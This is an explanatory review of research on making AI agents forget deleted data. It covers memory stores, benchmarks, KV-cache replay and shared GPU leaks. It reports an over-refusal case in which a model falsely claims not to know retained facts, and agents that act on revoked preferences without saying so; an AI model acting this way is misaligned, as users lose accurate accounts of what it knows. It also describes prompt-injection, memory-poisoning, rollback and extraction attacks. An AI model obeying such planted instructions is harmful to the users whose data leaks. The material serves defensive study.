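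*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) planted test secrets, such as "my new apartment door code is 28352", in conversations and had different models write memories from them. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model copied the exact secret into a summary or extracted fact in 14 of 35 cases. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 10 of 11, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in 60 of 71. None of these figures is a general rate for AI agents.

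Those last two rates are far above 20 percent, although language models wrote these memories too. The wording of the canaries probably explains part of the difference. A model that has to list key personal facts may leave out a "session token" but keep a door code, which a user would want an assistant to remember. The studies also measured different things, since Ameur and colleagues counted copies in the stored memories and Chen and colleagues counted what the agent revealed when asked.

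How much a model copies into its memories also depends on how much text it reads at once. When the larger Qwen model wrote memories from four messages at a time instead of whole sessions, it copied the exact secret for 68 of the 71 canaries. These memories also led to better answers to questions about the conversations. Better memory software may therefore leave more behind when an operator deletes only the original message.

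### Deletion by provenance

The remedy in *AfterDeleteBench* is deletion by provenance, which uses the system's provenance log to trace every summary that drew on the deleted record. It removes those summaries and writes new ones from any other source records that remain. This brought recovery to zero in every setting where ordinary deletion had left the secret recoverable, including the tests with separate parts.

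The log was complete because the test software had created every summary itself. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, examined what happens when the log is incomplete. Their system first withdraws everything derived from a deleted item, so that the agent can't use it, and then rebuilds what it can. With a complete log, no affected item stayed in use. When they randomly dropped 1 percent of the links in the log, 17.7 percent of the affected items stayed in use, and with 5 percent missing, 61.8 percent did. A missing link can also hide everything the agent later made from the item it leads to. The losses are about what one would expect if finding each item depended on 19 links, all of which had to be present.

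Existing products are much further from this standard. Zhao and colleagues ran six memory systems with their normal update and search functions. After a deletion, the agent still had access to 70 to 90 percent of the affected items.

Even after a product deletes a memory, the text may survive elsewhere. Ameur and colleagues gave mem0, an open-source memory layer for agents, six messages containing three secrets. They then searched for the relevant memories and deleted every match. No active memory mentioned a secret after that, but all three secrets were still in the files, because mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history database, and its vector store had also kept the text.

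#### Which records count as sources

A provenance record also depends on what counts as a source. If a model reads 25 items and writes one summary, nobody can be sure which items influenced it. Ameur and colleagues' strict rule counts everything in the model's context as a source. A looser rule counts only the three items whose embeddings are closest to the summary's.

The strict rule left nothing recoverable in the tests. The looser rule deleted far less, but when the larger Qwen model summarized whole sessions, the topics of 13 of the 71 secrets remained readable. The looser rule had not linked those secrets to summaries that mentioned them.

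Under the strict rule, deleting one message can also delete many memories that retain nothing from it. If users delete a random share *p* of their messages, the probability that a memory based on *f* messages survives is about (1 − *p*)^*f*. When *p* is 1 percent, a memory based on 4 messages has a 96 percent chance of surviving, and one based on 180 has a 16 percent chance. Session summaries drew on about 180 messages on average, because the model also read earlier summaries while writing them. Deleting 1 percent of the messages erased 73 percent of session summaries, but only 3.8 percent of memories written from four messages at a time.

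Most of the damage could be repaired. After a 1 percent deletion, the score for answers based on session summaries fell from 27.8 to 13.8. It returned to 27.9 after the model rewrote the lost memories from the remaining messages. The rewriting took 19 minutes for 169 sessions on one powerful graphics card.

*Stashbird* (2026) describes a memory system with a more lenient deletion rule. The system records which conversations support each stored relation, such as the link between a person and a town, and deletes the relation only when none of those conversations remains. It also keeps affected summaries out of search results until it has rewritten them. If Anna mentioned her town in two conversations and deleted one, the system would keep the town. This is reasonable if she only wanted to remove the conversation, but not if she wanted the agent to forget where she lives.

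#### Keys that follow the copies

Provenance records that link a message to the copies derived from it can also extend cryptographic erasure to those copies. Epoch Key Rotation, which Chakraborttii and colleagues proposed for deleted vectors, does not help if a summary of the same message is encrypted with a different key. Ameur and colleagues adapted the method to delete single messages, then gave an attacker all the files and all the current keys. The attacker still recovered the secret, or at least its topic, for 67 of 71 canaries, compared with 70 after ordinary deletion.

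The paper's own design, LinEra, computes the key of each derived memory from the keys of all its sources. To forget a message, the operator changes the master key so that it can no longer produce that message's key but still produces the others. The system then can't compute the key of anything made from the message, so it doesn't have to find the copies. The attacker recovered nothing under this design. The method also makes copies in old backups unreadable, provided the backups contain only encrypted data and not an earlier master key.

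LinEra does not remove copies that left the system before the request. It also does not remove a summary from the context of a session that is already running, which requires other methods.

### What artificial strings cannot show

Random codes make these experiments easy to score, but they probably make forgetting look easier than it is, because summaries are more likely to preserve ordinary personal facts. In a stricter analysis of Gemma's answers, Chen and colleagues separated facts that an agent can express in its own words from those it must repeat exactly. Recall of the first kind fell only from about 44 to 43 percent with summarization, while recall of the second fell from 40 to 37 percent with key facts and to 32 percent with one-sentence summaries. The roughly 60 percent reduction in canary extraction is therefore weak evidence of whether a summary would drop Anna's gluten allergy.

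Ordinary facts are also harder to score than unique strings. A program can search replies for XQ7-VIOLET-3829, but a search for "gluten" would miss "she can't eat bread". Ordinary facts are easier to guess too, which makes it more important to have a control that was never exposed to them.

The largest difference is that a random code has only one origin, while many messages may point to the same personal fact. The security proof for LinEra assumes that source records are independent, which is true of random codes but rarely of records of a person's life. Someone could infer Anna's address from a parcel collection point, a complaint about a noisy tram line and a neighbor's party invitation, none of which the agent derived from the message she deleted.

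*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 456 secrets in long fictional conversations. In one case, a user asks an assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. No single message reveals the secret, but it can be worked out from a contract that names the firm, a public filing that names its owner, a record of a dinner that names her husband, and a staff list that gives his job.

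The researchers deleted the messages that stated each secret, along with everything the agent had made from them. They then showed a model the surviving evidence and asked a multiple-choice question that it could decline to answer. The model identified the secret in 85 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the memory system and the model. It never did so after the researchers removed the evidence as well. When the agents had to search for the evidence themselves, they answered correctly in only 17 to 77 percent of cases, so an agent that fails to answer may still hold enough evidence to work out the secret.

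Deleting more messages helped only partly. The researchers had a language model choose ten more to delete from twenty that the agent's search had found. The secret remained recoverable in 39 to 76 percent of cases, although deleting three well-chosen messages would have been enough on average. The search missed about half of the evidence, which often shared names with the request but little of its wording.

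Zhang and colleagues designed every secret to have such a trail, so their figures don't measure how often real conversations contain one. But where a trail exists, deletion by provenance can't remove it, because the remaining messages are themselves source records. A user may even ask an agent to forget something that nobody ever wrote down. One request in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark of forget requests in ordinary language, is to forget how long the user has lived in their current home, which the agent can work out from the address and move-in date.

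## Asking an agent to forget in conversation

The request to forget how long someone has lived in their home comes from BEMULA, a benchmark that *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* introduced in October 2026. It tests what happens when a user tells an agent to forget something. Anna can't open the vector index or the provenance log, so if she regrets sharing her address, she will probably type "please forget where I live" and trust the reply.

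Language models wrote 50 conversations between invented users and an assistant, ranging from about 100 to 3,500 messages. At 135 points, the user asks the assistant to forget something, and the scripted assistant confirms that it has. The researchers fed the conversations to six memory systems, message by message, and then asked questions in fresh sessions, so every answer had to come from memory. For comparison, they also tested models without a memory system, which read the whole transcript each time. They describe BEMULA as the first benchmark dedicated to this problem, although *GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had tested explicit removal requests in June, in assistants shared by several people.

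### Six kinds of request

| What the user wants forgotten | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32 | A medical check-up in December 2024 |
| Several facts together | 23 | A plan to study critical care nursing and a favorite cycling trail |
| A whole category | 26 | All financial information |
| An inference | 13 | How long the user has lived in their current home |
| A period of time | 20 | Everything from around June 2024 |
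| An old value, with a new one to replace it | 21 | A taste for Thai, Mexican and vegetarian food, now Italian |

Some requests to forget take more interpretation than others. A user who wants June 2024 forgotten does not list that month's events, so the system has to work out that a career change happened then. Some requests never use words like "forget" or "delete". When a user asks the system to forget an inference, the researchers accept either deleting the facts behind it or keeping them and no longer drawing the inference.

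### How the researchers scored forgetting

A system that never stored a fact would appear to have forgotten it perfectly. Each conversation therefore has a control version in which small talk replaces the request to forget and the reply. Unlike the never-exposed control in *AfterDeleteBench*, this control agent saw the fact, but nobody asked it to forget.

The 1,742 questions form five suites. Retention questions test whether the system can produce the fact in the control version. Forgetting questions use the same wording after the request to forget, and the correct answer is usually that the information is unavailable. Preservation questions, three for each conversation, cover facts that the user never asked to remove. Relearning questions test whether the system can still learn something similar, such as the name of a new graduate program.

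The attack suite has five ways to extract the forgotten fact. The attacker asks indirectly, tells the model it is a personal assistant with full access to the records, tells it to disregard earlier deletion requests, guesses the fact and asks for confirmation, or has the model piece the fact together from related notes. A language model graded all the answers and agreed with a human on 98 of 100 sampled ones.

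### What each system did with the request

No system passed more than 2 of the 135 requests, or 1.5 percent. In 16 of the 19 combinations of system and model, none passed. These are the scores with GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, as percentages of the questions in each suite:

| System | Retention | Forgetting | Preservation | Resisting attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript, no memory system | 84.4 | 26.8 | 73.3 | 27.6 |
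| Naive RAG | 75.9 | 14.7 | 67.3 | 12.9 |
| SimpleMem | 93.3 | 16.1 | 82.7 | 18.7 |
| LightMem | 92.9 | 17.9 | 88.0 | 18.0 |
| A-MEM | 80.4 | 33.0 | 59.3 | 24.7 |
| Mem0 | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 |
| LangMem | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 |

Naive RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), the simplest of the memory systems, saves every message with its embedding and retrieves the five closest matches to a question. It saves "Forget my address" as one more message and keeps the message that contains the address.

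SimpleMem compresses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them, so a request to forget can affect only the notes from the stretch that contains it. LightMem can update and merge its notes, but it does so offline, too late to affect its answers in this test. Its score may not reflect what it would still store a day later.

A-MEM writes a note for every message and can rewrite related older notes when it does. A request to forget a fact therefore sometimes causes it to overwrite that fact, although it cannot delete notes while processing a conversation. With GPT-5.6-Luna, A-MEM passed 46 percent of the forgetting questions about single facts, more than any other memory system tested.

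Mem0 probably scored low because the version tested could not delete memories through conversation, an explanation the paper does not discuss. The researchers describe a design in which a model compares each new message with existing memories and decides whether to add, update or delete. According to Mem0's *SDK & Tools*, version 2.0.0 dropped that design on April 14, 2026, and conversations have only added memories since. An outside code review titled *Mem0* (May 2026) found the same in the open-source version. The researchers do not name the version they tested, but if it was 2.0.0 or later, no request in conversation could have deleted anything. That would fit Mem0's score of zero on single facts with GPT-5.6-Luna.

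Mem0 explains that automatic overwriting sometimes erased key details and automatic deletion sometimes removed facts that mattered later. With the redesign, which also changed how the software searches, its score on the LongMemEval memory benchmark rose from 67.8 to 93.4, according to Mem0's migration guide, *Platform*. A benchmark that tests only recall gives developers little reason to build deletion into a memory system.

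LangMem was the only system with a working way to delete memories during a conversation, and the researchers had to switch it on. It can delete only the memories it retrieves while processing the current messages. The version that manages its own storage retrieves five by default, according to LangChain's *Memory API Reference*. A request to delete all financial information can easily involve more than five memories, and the relevant ones are harder to find in a large store. LangMem's forgetting score fell from 66.7 percent on the shortest conversations to 21.9 percent on the longest.

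### Deleting or refusing too much

LangMem also deleted facts that nobody had asked it to remove, including a user's street address. This over-deletion may explain only part of its low preservation score, 20.0 percent. A system earns credit on a preservation question only if it also answered correctly in the control version, and LangMem had stored only about half of the facts tested for retention, so many of the "lost" facts may never have been in its memory. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which extracted facts much better, LangMem scored 92.0 percent on retention, 40.6 percent on forgetting and 74.0 percent on preservation.

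A model that reads the whole transcript cannot delete anything. It can only follow the instruction not to use a fact, which is behavioral suppression. DeepSeek did this best, with a forgetting score of 53.6 percent, but its preservation score was only 46.0 percent. In 66 of its 81 preservation failures, it gave a blanket reply that it did not have the information, which the researchers call over-refusal. To Anna, this would look much like over-deletion. After she asked the agent to forget her address, it would claim not to know about her gluten allergy, even though both facts would still be in the transcript.

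### Replaced facts

When a user replaces an old value with a new one, the forgetting question asks only for the new value. An agent that answers "Italian" passes even if it has kept the note about Thai food. With GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek, every system answered at least 61.9 percent of these questions correctly. When the researchers attacked the old values, however, no system scored above 30.5 percent.

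These questions also raise the overall forgetting scores. Mem0 scored 8.5 percent with GPT-5.6-Luna, or 19 of 224 questions. If each of the 21 replacement requests had one question, at least 13 of the 19 correct answers came from learning a new value and at most 6 from actual forgetting.

Mem0 now deliberately keeps old facts when a user's information changes. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, Mem0 keeps both facts so that the agent can tell where the user used to live. But if the user later has only the San Francisco entry deleted, the New York entry is still in memory and may become the best match for "where do I live?" In May 2026, Mem0 added an option that also deletes the older memories a deleted one had replaced. The option is off by default, according to Mem0.

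### How strict the pass mark is

A request passes only if the system correctly answers every question about it and all three preservation questions for that conversation, about 15 questions on average. A system that answered each question correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would pass about 21 percent of requests. All the requests in a conversation share the same preservation questions, so a single lost fact can cause several requests to fail.

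The attack questions lower the pass rate further. A system gets credit for resisting an attack only if the same attack worked in the control version. A model that always refuses the prompt to disregard earlier deletion requests therefore gets no credit for refusing, and the deletion request counts as failed. For the same reason, the attack scores can't be converted into leak rates. LangMem with DeepSeek had the highest attack score of any system, at 35.7 percent. The researchers conclude that it leaked the fact in roughly two thirds of attacks, but some of those attacks may have failed in both versions.

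Attacks that ask the model to confirm a guess can also mislead, because a model that tends to agree may say yes about a fact it no longer has. A control that was never exposed to the fact would reveal this, but BEMULA has none.

The 1.5 percent figure therefore makes forgetting look rarer than it was, but the scores on plain questions are still poor. Mem0 with GPT-5.6-Luna produced 89.7 percent of the facts in the control version, so missing facts explain at most about 10 percentage points of its failure rate, and it failed at least 81 percent of the forgetting questions for other reasons. LangMem with the same model probably forgot more than half of the facts it had stored, which is better than the table suggests. The conversations were all synthetic and came from one set of programs, so the exact rates may not carry over to real users.

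### Delete functions for developers

The researchers chose not to call the delete functions that memory systems offer developers, because users can normally reach an agent only through conversation. Mem0's *Delete Memory* describes functions that remove one memory by its identifier, up to 1,000 memories at once, or everything stored for a particular user, agent or session. A system that fails every request in BEMULA can therefore still have a working delete function.

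These functions can leave copies too, such as the deleted text that Ameur and colleagues found in Mem0's history database. The open-source version also keeps each session's ten most recent messages in a separate store, so a fact may stay there until newer messages push it out. For the hosted service, Mem0's *Memory History* lists fields for a memory's earlier text and for the conversation that led to each change, but does not specify how long this history lasts after a deletion. Ellipsis, another company with a memory service for agents, keeps deleted content in the memory's history "for forensics", according to its *DELETE /memories/{memory_id}*.

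Mem0 promises in a marketing guide that a deletion request leads to "absolute physical data removal", but its release notes record several failures to achieve this. Until version 2.0.15, the function for deleting all of a user's memories read only the first page of results, often about 100 entries, and silently left the rest. Until a fix in June 2026, one variant of the function could also stop at the first error, leaving some memories undeleted. Before version 1.0.6, the same function wiped the entire vector store, including other users' memories.

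Developers can connect the two routes. Mem0 offers a tool that lets an agent delete its own memories when a user asks. BEMULA did not test this arrangement. Requests could then reach the store, which would remove one cause of failure, but the agent would still have to find every memory the request covers, including indirect clues such as the noisy tram line. Deleting everything stored for Anna would avoid the search, but the agent would also lose the record of her gluten allergy.

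## Removing something a running agent has already read

A delete function removes stored memories, but if Anna's session is still running when she uses it, her address remains in the agent's context and in its KV cache, which holds the intermediate results the model keeps for text it has read. The agent may also have put the address in a summary and planned a taxi ride around it. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei et al., 2026) describes how to remove an item from all of these without restarting the session. The method also applies to a malicious instruction that an agent picks up from a web page, which the user may never have seen.

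### A twin that never saw the item

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh and colleagues compared each agent with a never-exposed control. Yao and colleagues turn that comparison into a definition of forgetting. They treat a session as a series of steps. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*(*t*), such as a message, a stored memory or a tool's reply, and its state changes:

*R*(*t*) = *F*(*R*(*t* − 1), *o*(*t*))

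The state *R* includes the KV cache, the working memory and any plans the agent has not yet carried out. *F* stands for the model and the software around it. If the model's random choices are fixed, the same state and observation always lead to the same next state.

Suppose an item *z* first arrives at step *τ* and the session has reached step *T*. Now imagine a twin that receives the same observations, except that *z* is missing from the one at step *τ*. If *R*′(*t*) is the twin's state, a forgetting method *U* is exact when

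*U*(*R*(*T*), *z*) = *R*′(*T*)

This rules out forgetting too much as well as too little. The agent may not keep or use Anna's address, but it must still know about her gluten allergy, because the twin does. When the model picks its words at random, the definition instead requires the two agents to behave the same way on average, within a small tolerance.

### Why the cost depends on when the item arrived

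The agent and its twin start in the same state and receive the same observations before step *τ*, so their states match after every step before *τ*. The operator can therefore keep everything the agent computed before the item arrived.

Every step from *τ* on reads the whole state before it, which contains the item or something the model computed from it. A restaurant tip at step 35 may not mention Anna's address, but the model wrote it with the address in its input. Some of this later work may be independent of the item, but the operator can't prove that without a way to trace how each word influenced the result.

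The minimum number of runs of *F* follows from these two facts. Yao and colleagues assume that a forgetting method can only look up what the real session stored or run *F* to advance by one step. In the worst case, the item changed every state from *τ* on, so the last stored state that the twin shares is *R*(*τ* − 1). Getting from there to step *T* takes *T* − *τ* + 1 runs of *F*, and no exact method can do it in fewer.

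Suppose Anna's session has 40 steps and she types her address at step 31. The state after step 30 does not contain the address, so the operator has to repeat only steps 31 to 40, which is 10 steps instead of the 40 needed to restart the session. If she had typed her address at step 2, exact removal would take 39 steps, only one fewer than restarting.

### Rewinding and replaying the session

A method called Provenance-Guided Selective Replay reaches this minimum. While the agent works, the software records what went into each reply, plan, tool call and summary. It also sets checkpoints, which take up only a few kilobytes because they hold positions in the session and references to saved copies of the environment, not copies of the cache.

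When Anna asks the agent to forget her address, the software looks up the step at which the address arrived and everything the agent made from it. It then crops the KV cache. The keys and values of each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so cutting off everything from step 31 onward leaves exactly the cache the agent had after step 30. (If the host also keeps a copy to reuse in other requests, possibly from other users, cropping this one does not remove it.)

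Finally, the software replays steps 31 to 40 without the address. Anna's request for a taxi from home no longer includes where home is, and the model writes new replies, summaries and plans from there. The software can reuse the recorded results of tools that only look something up, or run those tools again on the saved environment. It simulates tools with lasting effects and checks each call's identifier against earlier calls, so that the replay does not book a second taxi.

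### Results on three test suites

Yao and colleagues adapted sessions from three benchmarks. In 100 sessions from LongMemEval, the item to be forgotten was a personal fact from the agent's memory. In 100 from ToolSandbox, it was an identifier in a tool's reply. The other 80 sessions came from AgentDojo, which covers tasks such as banking and travel. The agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and used the item in an answer and sometimes in a summary or plan. The researchers then applied each forgetting method to a copy of the same state. They counted a leak if the item appeared in the agent's next answer, in a tool call or in something it saved to memory.

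| What the operator does | Leaks during an ordinary task | Leaks under at least one of six probes | Avoids a provider because of a revoked preference, or by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletes the memory record | 86–100% | Not reported | 100% |
| Tells the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% |
| Removes the source but keeps derived copies | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% |
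| Replays the session selectively | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Restarts the session without the item | 0% | 0% | 32% |

Deleting the memory record made no difference on any suite. This follows almost directly from the setup, since the deletion did not change the running session, but Yao and colleagues argue that current products work the same way. On ToolSandbox, 98 percent of these leaks were in the parts of tool calls that determine where an action goes, so a leftover address would be more likely to send a taxi to the wrong place than to appear in a reply.

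An instruction to forget produced no leaks on AgentDojo, but only because the test task never called for the item. The researchers then tried six probes on 30 sessions from each suite. They gave the model the ordinary task, asked for the item directly, had the model think aloud, asked what it had been told to forget, had it list what it knew, and gave it the start of a sentence to complete. At least one probe recovered the item in every session. Asking the model what it had been told to forget was enough by itself in 87 to 100 percent of cases.

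Selective replay leaked nothing under any probe. When it and a restarted agent used the same random choices, they produced exactly the same text in all 450 comparisons.

Replay recomputed 133 tokens on average, while a full restart recomputed 1,235, about nine times as many. A restart with ordinary prompt caching recomputed only 202, so most of the saving does not need the new method. The rest came from later turns that had nothing to do with the item, which the software could read back in instead of having the model write them again. The researchers made half of the later turns independent of the item and told the software which ones they were. When none were independent, replay recomputed as many tokens as a restart with prompt caching.

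The main findings held for two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, where replay recomputed about a quarter to a third as many tokens as a full restart. All of these sessions were little more than a thousand tokens long. An agent that runs for weeks would have far more to replay if it had read the item early on.

### Cutting only the item from the cache

Deleting only the keys and values of a short item, such as an address, avoids recomputing everything after it. When Yao and colleagues tried this, the agent still leaked the item in 13 percent of AgentDojo sessions, 63 percent of LongMemEval sessions and 93 percent of ToolSandbox sessions, because the model had used the item to compute the keys and values of later words. The deletion also made agents' tool use differ more from that of their twins. They scored 0.47 on a measure of this difference, compared with 0.38 for agents that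 had forgotten nothing.

Deleting the item and everything derived from it stopped the leaks, but the agents still scored 0.23. They lacked the summaries and plans that the twin would have made without the item, and only replay produced these.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, reached the same conclusion about the cache and looked for an approximation that needs less computation. They trained a small add-on to the model that replaces the item's keys and values with new ones, chosen to counteract the traces in the later text. The amount of computation depends on the length of the item, not on how much text follows it. As the context grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, their method took 30 percent longer, while the time for exact recomputation rose more than seventeenfold.

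The approximation nearly matched recomputation when the model had to ignore one of two random numbers planted in a long text. It was less accurate than recomputation, but 2.9 to 10.7 times faster, on questions about long documents and on a test in which an imported instruction file told the model to choose the wrong tool. The later text still carries traces of the erased words, and the tests measured whether the model answered correctly, not whether someone could extract those words. The method therefore seems better suited to removing an outdated search result than to removing Anna's address.

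### Influence without disclosure

Most of these tests search for the item in what the agent writes, so an agent that acts on the item without mentioning it would pass. Yao and colleagues tested for this separately, using 30 scenarios in which a user had ruled out one provider and later revoked that preference. The agent then chose between that provider and a nearly equivalent one. They ran each scenario twice, swapping the order of the options.

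Agents that had never seen the preference avoided the provider 32 percent of the time. After the operator deleted the memory record or told the agent to forget, the agent avoided the provider every time, just as it did when nobody had revoked the preference. It never gave the preference as its reason. If Anna told her agent to avoid a taxi firm and later changed her mind, the agent could keep booking the firm's rival, and she would not find the reason in its replies or by searching its messages.

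Comparing the agent with its twin makes such influence measurable. When the operator removed the original message but kept the derived copies, the agent avoided the provider 80 percent of the time. The twin avoided it 32 percent of the time, so the revoked preference accounts for about 48 percentage points. The estimate would have been 30 points if we had assumed that an unbiased agent chooses each provider half the time.

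The researchers also tried removing the item's exact words from the whole transcript and rebuilding the session from the rest. The agent still avoided the provider every time. When they also removed the provider's name, the avoidance rate fell to 35 percent, close to the twin's. Redaction can therefore work if the operator knows every revealing word in advance and removes it from every derived copy, but models often paraphrase a preference when they take notes.

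### Instructions that someone planted

Anna knows what she wants forgotten, but a user whose agent has read a planted instruction may not know that it has read anything harmful. In a June 2026 account of how it protects agent memory, Microsoft describes a hypothetical case in which an assistant reads a shared document containing hidden instructions and does nothing unusual. Days later, an unrelated message causes it to act on the instructions and change its memory, and from then on the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule. Blocking the document at that point would not help, because the agent has already read it. The delay also makes it harder for investigators to trace the harm to its source.

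Less dramatic attempts are already common. In February, security researchers at Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 prompts from 31 companies over 60 days, designed to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted source. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on ordinary business websites. The researchers counted attempts, and say that success varied between assistants and over time. They advise users to review their assistant's saved memories, delete any they do not recognize, and clear the memory from time to time. Deleting a memory removes the stored entry, but a conversation that has already loaded it needs a restart or a replay.

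Controls on what an agent may do with untrusted data don't remove the data either. Yao and colleagues tested a control that stops such data from reaching sensitive parts of tool calls. The item still leaked through free text in 92 to 100 percent of sessions. Adding replay reduced the leak rate to zero.

#### Removing the bad entry and keeping the good ones

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can clean up their own memories. In one of its 310 cases, a document gives payment details that are valid until the end of June. The agent saves the details without the date, and in July it pays an invoice to an account that is no longer in use. The researchers ran the cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The planted content stayed in memory in 84 percent of cases, and in half of all cases the agent later acted on it with a real effect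 in the test environment.

When the researchers asked the agents to repair their memories, without naming the bad entry, the agents removed or neutralized it in 86.3 percent of the poisoned cases. They did this and kept every legitimate memory they were supposed to keep in only 56.1 percent. The latter rate ranged from 21 to 93 percent, and both extremes came from the same memory system, A-MEM, with different agent software and models. A language model judged the results and agreed with human annotators about 91 percent of the time.

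Knowing where each memory came from helps with removing harmful ones. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, planted 30 harmful entries in a memory store and compared seven clean-up procedures. The score combined how much planted content each procedure removed, how much useful memory it kept, and whether the bad content came back. Doing nothing and wiping the whole store both scored zero. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64. Software that looks for suspicious wording scored 0.036, because a plausible false fact contains no suspicious wording. Munirathinam built both the memory format and the benchmark, so other researchers need to repeat the comparison.

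No automatic procedure could remove an instruction that someone mixed into a legitimate memory without also destroying the legitimate part. If a note says that Anna can't eat gluten and should always book through a certain website, deleting the note also deletes the record of her allergy. Munirathinam's software sets such entries aside for a person to review.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents DREAM, a system that reduces the influence of memories instead of deleting them. It gives each memory a weight between 0 and 1, and ranks memories for retrieval by their weight times their similarity to the question. Between tasks, it adds a little random noise to every embedding and measures how stable each memory is. Memories that look unusually fragile gradually lose weight, while useful and stable ones regain it. Against one kind of attack, in which a hidden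 trigger phrase brings up a planted memory, DREAM cut the success rate by more than 95 percent.

Lowering a memory's weight is easier to reverse than deleting it if the system flags the wrong one. But the planted text stays in storage, so this would not satisfy a request to erase personal data. The method also relies on most memories being harmless, because the system flags entries that differ from the rest.

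#### Going back to an earlier state

An operator can also restore an agent's entire earlier state. In *ElephantAgent*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an outside service insert an instruction into an agent's session. The instruction stayed in the unprotected agent's saved state in all ten trials. With their protection, the system returned to the last clean state in all ten. Unlike selective replay, restoring an earlier state also discards any legitimate work the agent did after that state was saved.

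Restoring an old state can itself be dangerous. In another of their tests, an organization had withdrawn its permission to send confidential code to an outside reviewer. An attacker restored an older copy of the agent's memory, in which the permission was still valid, and the unprotected agent sent the code in all ten trials. Five existing defenses also failed in at least seven of ten trials, because the old memory contained nothing malicious. ElephantAgent prevented this by keeping a record of the latest approved state on separate, protected machines.

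If the provenance record is unclear, an operator can decide what to keep instead of what to remove. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a system that treats every untrusted message the agent could see as a possible cause of the problem. It rebuilds the context only from the original task, its constraints, verified claims and a structured note on what went wrong. This does not require a complete record of what the agent derived from what, but it discards useful information that the system has not verified.

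When several agents work together, one may pass the planted content to another before anyone notices. *Airlock* (2026) describes a system that tracks such content from agent to agent. An agent counts as contaminated only if it used another agent's output after that output became contaminated. By default, the system pauses contaminated agents, cuts off their outgoing connections and holds back any actions they have not yet completed. The hold matters because a clean-up cannot recall completed actions.

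### What replay cannot undo

The proof for selective replay assumes that the agent has done nothing irreversible in the outside world since the item arrived. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent knows, which an operator can always rewind, from what it has changed in the world. A person can send a correction after an email or cancel a ticket for a fee, but neither restores the earlier situation.

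*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a situation exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A taxi booking with Anna's address fails the third condition as soon as the company receives it. Restoring even a private file can also go wrong. In the paper's experiments, restoring an agent's saved copy of a file wiped out changes that someone else had made since the copy was saved.

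Replay can also cause new harm. A model rarely writes the same request twice, so after a rollback the agent may send a slightly different payment order, which the bank treats as a new one. *Always-On Agents* recommends recording irreversible actions and reusing the recorded result instead of sending the request again. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey describe any way to roll back.

Human replies are harder to replay than tool results. Suppose the agent answers Anna's message by asking whether she means the house by the tram stop, and she writes "yes, the one with the green door". The twin would not have asked, so Anna would not have written this reply. Selective replay leaves her later messages unchanged except for the item itself, so her reply could give the agent a clue to the removed address. The method also doesn't remove anything from the model's weights.

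Complete removal depends on an accurate provenance record. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, the test software labeled every later turn correctly, so the results don't show what happens when links are missing. Zhao and colleagues found that a few lost links could leave many items in use in memory stores, and in a running session one missing link can be enough to leave information behind. If the agent had also read Anna's address in a calendar entry at step 12, and the record showed only her message at step 31, cropping the cache after step 30 would leave the address in it. An operator who is unsure of the record can return to an earlier checkpoint. This means rerunning more steps but is just as exact, provided the replay also removes the address from the calendar entry.

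The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that operators report which derived items they repaired and tested, which they could not reach, and what they are still unsure about. Anna's operator might tell her that it has replayed the session and rewritten the summary, that the taxi company still has her address, and that it has not checked her calendar.

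## Caches and graphics memory shared between users

Replaying Anna's session removes her address from that session's KV cache. But the company hosting the model may have kept another copy of the cache to speed up later requests, and the graphics chip that ran the model may still hold numbers it computed from her words. Researchers have shown that other users of the same machine or service can sometimes detect such traces.

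### Graphics chips that did not clear their memory

Language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which execute a series of short programs called kernels. A kernel might multiply two matrices and keep the numbers it reuses in a small, fast region called local memory. When the kernel finishes, the next kernel uses the same region, even if that kernel belongs to another user.

Some GPUs did not clear local memory between programs. *LeftoverLocals*, a January 2024 report by the security firm Trail of Bits, named Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination as the affected makers. NVIDIA and Arm said their chips did not have the flaw, and the firm did not observe it on the Intel hardware it tested. The attack program could be shorter than ten lines because it only had to read local memory it had not written to.

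On a large AMD card, the program could read about 5.5 megabytes at a time, which added up to about 181 megabytes over one query to a model with 7 billion parameters. Most of this was fragments of the model's weights and intermediate results. The weight fragments were enough to identify which public model the victim was using. The attacker then waited for the model to reach its last layer, whose input was only about 4 kilobytes and fit entirely in local memory. Multiplying this input by the layer's public weights gave the next token of the victim's reply. The attack recovered what the model wrote, so it would have exposed Anna's address if the agent repeated it.

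The attacker had to run a program on the same machine while the victim was using the model. Trail of Bits thought large cloud providers were unlikely to share GPUs in this way, but could not confirm it. The researchers replaced one of the model software's routines with a more typical one, which made the demonstration simpler.

Apple fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 chips, although an M2 laptop still had it in January 2024. Imagination released a fix, and Qualcomm patched some devices. AMD began releasing driver updates in May 2024 and was still planning some for October 2025, according to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*. The updates add a mode that runs programs on the GPU one at a time and clears data between them. The mode slows down shared machines and is off by default, so an updated machine is still exposed until an administrator turns it on.

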